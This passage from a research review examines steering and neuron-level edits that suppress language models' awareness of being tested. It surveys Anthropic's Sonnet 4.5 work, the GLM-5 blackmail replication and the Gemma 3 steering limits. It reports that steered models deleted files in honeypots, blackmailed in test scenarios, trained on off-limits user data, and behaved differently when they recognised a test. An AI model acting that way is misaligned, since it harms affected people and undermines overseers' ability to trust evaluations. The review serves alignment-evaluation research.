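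Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent this recognition and steered the model away from each one separately.

| Source of the vectors | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features that grew more active on misalignment tests during training | 4 | Fake or suspicious content; rationalism and AI safety |
| Other features, found by methods such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test | 6 | Living in a simulation or dream; fantasy and fiction |
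| Differences between paired prompts | 4 | A fictional scenario minus a real one; undergoing testing minus having a conversation |

Anthropic steered at every token, scaling the feature vectors to a fixed multiple of the residual stream's average norm at the relevant layer. It chose the strength by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't badly damage the text, and used a classifier to remove garbled answers.

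All 14 vectors reduced stated awareness. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8–9%, though most rates were zero or between 1% and 5%. A rate of 2% is only about two answers. Ten random features of the same length reduced stated awareness by less and produced no misaligned actions.

| Test | Stated awareness, unedited | Misaligned, unedited | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
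|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the vectors. Almost all of them reduced its stated awareness of being tested to zero, and some raised its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably explained part of the improvement during training, and that the model had also improved in ways unrelated to this awareness.

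Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in real use could be higher than 8% if the model still recognised many of the tests, or lower if the steering itself caused some of the misbehaviour. Different vectors may also have led to misaligned actions on different prompts. If two vectors each led to misaligned actions on eight prompts, the total number of prompts affected could be anywhere from eight to 16. Anthropic reported a rate for each vector but not how much the prompts overlapped.

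Anthropic also steered the model in 50 longer audits, in which another model played out a scenario over several turns. These audits needed weaker steering to keep the text coherent. Several vectors increased behaviour that the auditing model flagged as concerning, and the largest effects were well outside the range for random features. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and didn't pursue harmful goals unprompted.

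One possible explanation is that steering simply made the model worse at reasoning. In the honeypot about the compliance scan, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which fits that explanation. But in one audit it trained a system on user data marked as off limits while writing that this broke the rules, so it hadn't overlooked the problem in that case.

### Whether lost awareness caused the change

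An edit meant to suppress awareness could also act directly on honesty or caution. Anthropic considered this less likely because its prompt pairs didn't mention good or bad behaviour. The random features help rule out general disturbance, but their lengths matched only those of the ten feature vectors. The four vectors from prompt pairs had different lengths, so the comparison is weaker for them.

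A replication on GLM-5, an open-weight model, suggests that random directions are too weak a control. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that the team also made vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to testing. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering with the vector from this pair changed the blackmail rate about as much as steering with a vector for evaluation awareness.

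Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and many statements that the scenario was a test. The wording of a sentence pair is therefore a poor guide to what the resulting vector does. The bookshelf vector may have changed the blackmail rate partly by changing how often the model recognised the test. If so, the result doesn't show that awareness is irrelevant to blackmail.

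Drug trials have a similar problem with inert placebos, because patients who notice side effects may guess that they received the real drug. Some antidepressant trials have therefore used an active placebo, a drug that has similar side effects but is not expected to affect depression. A vector from an unrelated sentence pair is closer to an active placebo than a random direction is, because it comes from a difference between real activations. The comparison fails if the unrelated vector also changes awareness, as the bookshelf vector seems to have done. An evaluator should therefore use many unrelated pairs and measure awareness under each one.

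Other experiments show how easily these concepts mix:

- *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy and with features related to scheming. Both raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount.
- *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* steered a Qwen model between expecting a human evaluator and expecting an automated one. In two scenarios, about murder and corporate espionage, steering towards the human made the model behave better. In a blackmail scenario, the only effect was a slight improvement from steering towards the automated grader. A reply to the post suggested that training may have linked the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour, in which case the vector would carry more than a belief about grading.

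*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and made it act as if it were deployed. This is a cleaner test than Sonnet 4.5 because the researchers knew what deployed behaviour looked like, which Anthropic couldn't know for Sonnet 4.5. But a habit learned in a short round of extra training may depend on fewer circuits than recognition that develops over a whole training run.

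### Why silence doesn't prove that recognition is gone

Suppose a model's recognition that it is being tested acts through two routes, one that leads it to mention the test and another that makes it act more carefully. If an edit blocks only the first route, the model stops mentioning the test but still acts more carefully. An evaluator who relied on what the model wrote would wrongly conclude that it behaves well even when it doesn't recognise a test.

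Models can distinguish tests from ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models. A probe at the best layer distinguished benchmark prompts from real user conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe may partly detect differences in topic or style, although the researchers built it from prompt pairs that differed only in whether they described a test.

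The probe's score also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. The correlations are low partly because few answers mention a test. If only 6% do, even a perfect probe can reach a rank correlation of only about 0.41, and in the model that mentioned tests least often the limit was about 0.07. The low correlations therefore don't show that recognising a test and mentioning it are unrelated, but they do rule out using one as a substitute for the other.

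Anthropic found suggestive evidence of unspoken recognition in Sonnet 4.5 by exaggerating how it differed from Sonnet 4:

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

With α = 1, the amplified model mentioned tests more often and sometimes earlier. In one scenario, the amplified model mentioned a test but Sonnet 4.5 didn't, so Sonnet 4.5's logits already slightly favoured mentioning one. However, amplification can exaggerate a tendency too weak to affect the original model's behaviour.

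The honeypot about the compliance scan is another hint, because steering the model away from the testing vector changed its behaviour even though the unedited model hadn't mentioned a test. Anthropic also looked for a link without steering, using 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of four awareness features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. These features seem to matter in ordinary runs, but they explain only a small part of the behaviour.

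For a later Claude model, Anthropic measured unspoken recognition of being tested with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. According to system card passages quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the unsteered model very often recognised a blackmail test without saying so, and steering substantially reduced this. One steering vector also raised the rate of misaligned behaviour above those of unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not above that of unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects.

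Willison quotes Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5, which omitted the full results from three kinds of extreme scenario because the company expected the model's unspoken awareness of being tested to be high in all of them.

By November 2026, Anthropic was routinely measuring models' internal awareness of being tested. In Claude Mythos 5.2, the measurements linked this awareness to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

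### Editing thousands of neurons at once

If a model can recognise a test in many ways, editing it at many sites should suppress that recognition better than using one vector. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried this on QwQ-32B and three training stages of OLMo 3 in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found sentences where a model's reasoning mentioned being tested, and ranked neurons by how differently they behaved in those sentences than in the rest of the reasoning. They then held the top-ranked neurons at their average activation from the other sentences.

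Stated awareness ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and test, and fixing 5,000 neurons reduced it to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, had little effect. Neurons found with one set of prompts also worked on others, and accuracy on general tests didn't change. In one comparison, fixing only 1,000 neurons reduced stated awareness more than steering away from a single direction did.

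This is good evidence that an edit at many sites can stop a model from writing that it is being tested, but the selection favoured neurons involved in writing about tests. To check whether the model still recognised tests without saying so, Feng and colleagues applied a probe to the same text with and without the edit. The edit lowered the probe's score more than fixing random neurons did. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, fixing 30,000 chosen neurons lowered the score by 1.98, and fixing random ones lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the 1.98 drop could therefore have come from disturbing the model in general.

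The researchers had also trained the probe on the unedited model. As with the earlier ablations, testing whether the information remained in another direction requires retraining the probe with the edit switched on.

In QwQ-32B, the neurons also contribute directly to refusals of harmful requests, so a change in safety scores after this edit may not come from the model losing awareness that it is being tested.

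### Which steps the published tests carried out

The table compares three attempts at suppression with the steps described in earlier sections.

| Step | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | QwQ-32B and OLMo 3 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a score | Yes: stated awareness and misaligned actions | Yes: stated awareness, with the sentence quoted as evidence | Yes: stated awareness and blackmail |
| Sweep the dose | No: strengths set by hand | Partly: 1,000 to 30,000 neurons | Yes: several strengths |
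| Search for remaining routes | No | Partly: a probe trained before the edit | Not reported |
| Test edits jointly | No: one vector at a time | Partly: many neurons together, without testing how groups interact | Partly: one vector at all layers |
| Measure side effects | Partly: garbled answers | Yes: general ability | Yes: mathematics and tool use |

A model's awareness of being tested is hard to measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that strong steering towards awareness occasionally made Qwen3-32B claim that its task was to run an evaluation. An automated grader at first counted these answers as awareness. The paper also separates recognising a test of ability from recognising a test of safety, because the two can affect behaviour differently. A single awareness score would not show a shift from one to the other.

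Anthropic's honeypot score could also miss partial changes, because the model always picked the most likely next token and so gave one fixed answer per prompt. Sampling several answers per prompt would reveal these changes.

Testing several strengths matters because, in GLM-5, a stronger intervention didn't always push behaviour further in the same direction. Anthropic also chose a strength by its visible effect without searching separately for the random features' best strength, which can overstate the result. Reporting results on held-out scenarios would reduce this problem.

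Testing the vectors jointly is probably the most useful missing step. Anthropic's 14 vectors form 91 pairs, so testing every pair on 100 prompts would take 9,100 answers. An evaluator could start by pairing vectors that fail to remove stated awareness on different prompts. If the model still behaves well when a pair reduces both stated awareness and the refitted probes' results to control levels, that is much better evidence of good behaviour than a null result from one vector.

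Changing the prompt is an easier check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model whose output contained a marker more often when the prompt suggested an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while steering vectors worked less well. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate a deployed model. Prompting may not work as well on a model that treats such reassurance as a sign of a test.

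### The Gemma 3 experiment

A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, questions whether steering will keep working on larger models. Its author asked Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is and tried to steer them from the correct answer, falcon, to "owl". The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. At each steering strength, the author measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how well the model solved five simple coding problems.

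The smaller models had a usable range of doses at which they gave the wrong answer and could still write code. As the dose increased, the larger models became incoherent before their answer changed. The author then asked the three smallest models two more questions, about geography and planets, using vectors that contrasted a wrong answer with the correct one. The usable range was again narrower in larger models.

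The author inferred that steering with a single vector may soon stop working. Weak steering lets the model recover, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did partway through an answer, and strong steering damages it. If steering strong enough to prevent recovery also damages the model, no useful strength is left. The author considers suppressing evaluation awareness a similar task, because it also means making a model treat something false as true.

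One reply to the post called the method the simplest form of steering and argued that better vectors might stay effective in larger models. Another strongly recommended steering more layers and suggested more varied questions. The author agreed that better methods needed testing and thought that false facts were probably an especially hard case. A well-known fact may be much harder to override than a vague inference that a conversation is a test. But the trend across model sizes worried the author more than the overall difficulty.

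The author attributes that trend to redundancy. Larger models may store facts in circuits spread over more layers, which one vector can't easily override. If so, the natural response is to edit more sites, and the earlier results from steering all layers with jointly trained vectors give some reason to expect this to help. The Gemma experiment didn't test this explanation, and its damage measure was rough because each coding problem was worth 20% of the score.

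Heidari and colleagues provide some independent support for the trend, using evaluation awareness instead of false facts. Steering towards awareness at one layer raised the judge's 0-to-3 score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and many settings produced empty answers. The largest increase was about 0.7 in the final 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter one, although the researchers steered only layers 22 to 40 of the larger model. These experiments added awareness, so they don't show that removing it becomes harder with size.

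The evidence from suppression is more encouraging. Anthropic's single vectors reduced Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested, and Feng and colleagues almost eliminated it in 32-billion-parameter models by editing many neurons. Steering can therefore work in large models, though a single crude vector probably becomes less dependable as models grow, especially against something they represent redundantly.

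Models could also learn to detect the edit. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report when someone had steered them. The best detected 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. A model that detects steering won't necessarily resist it, but if developers steer the model only during tests, it could treat the steering itself as evidence of a test.
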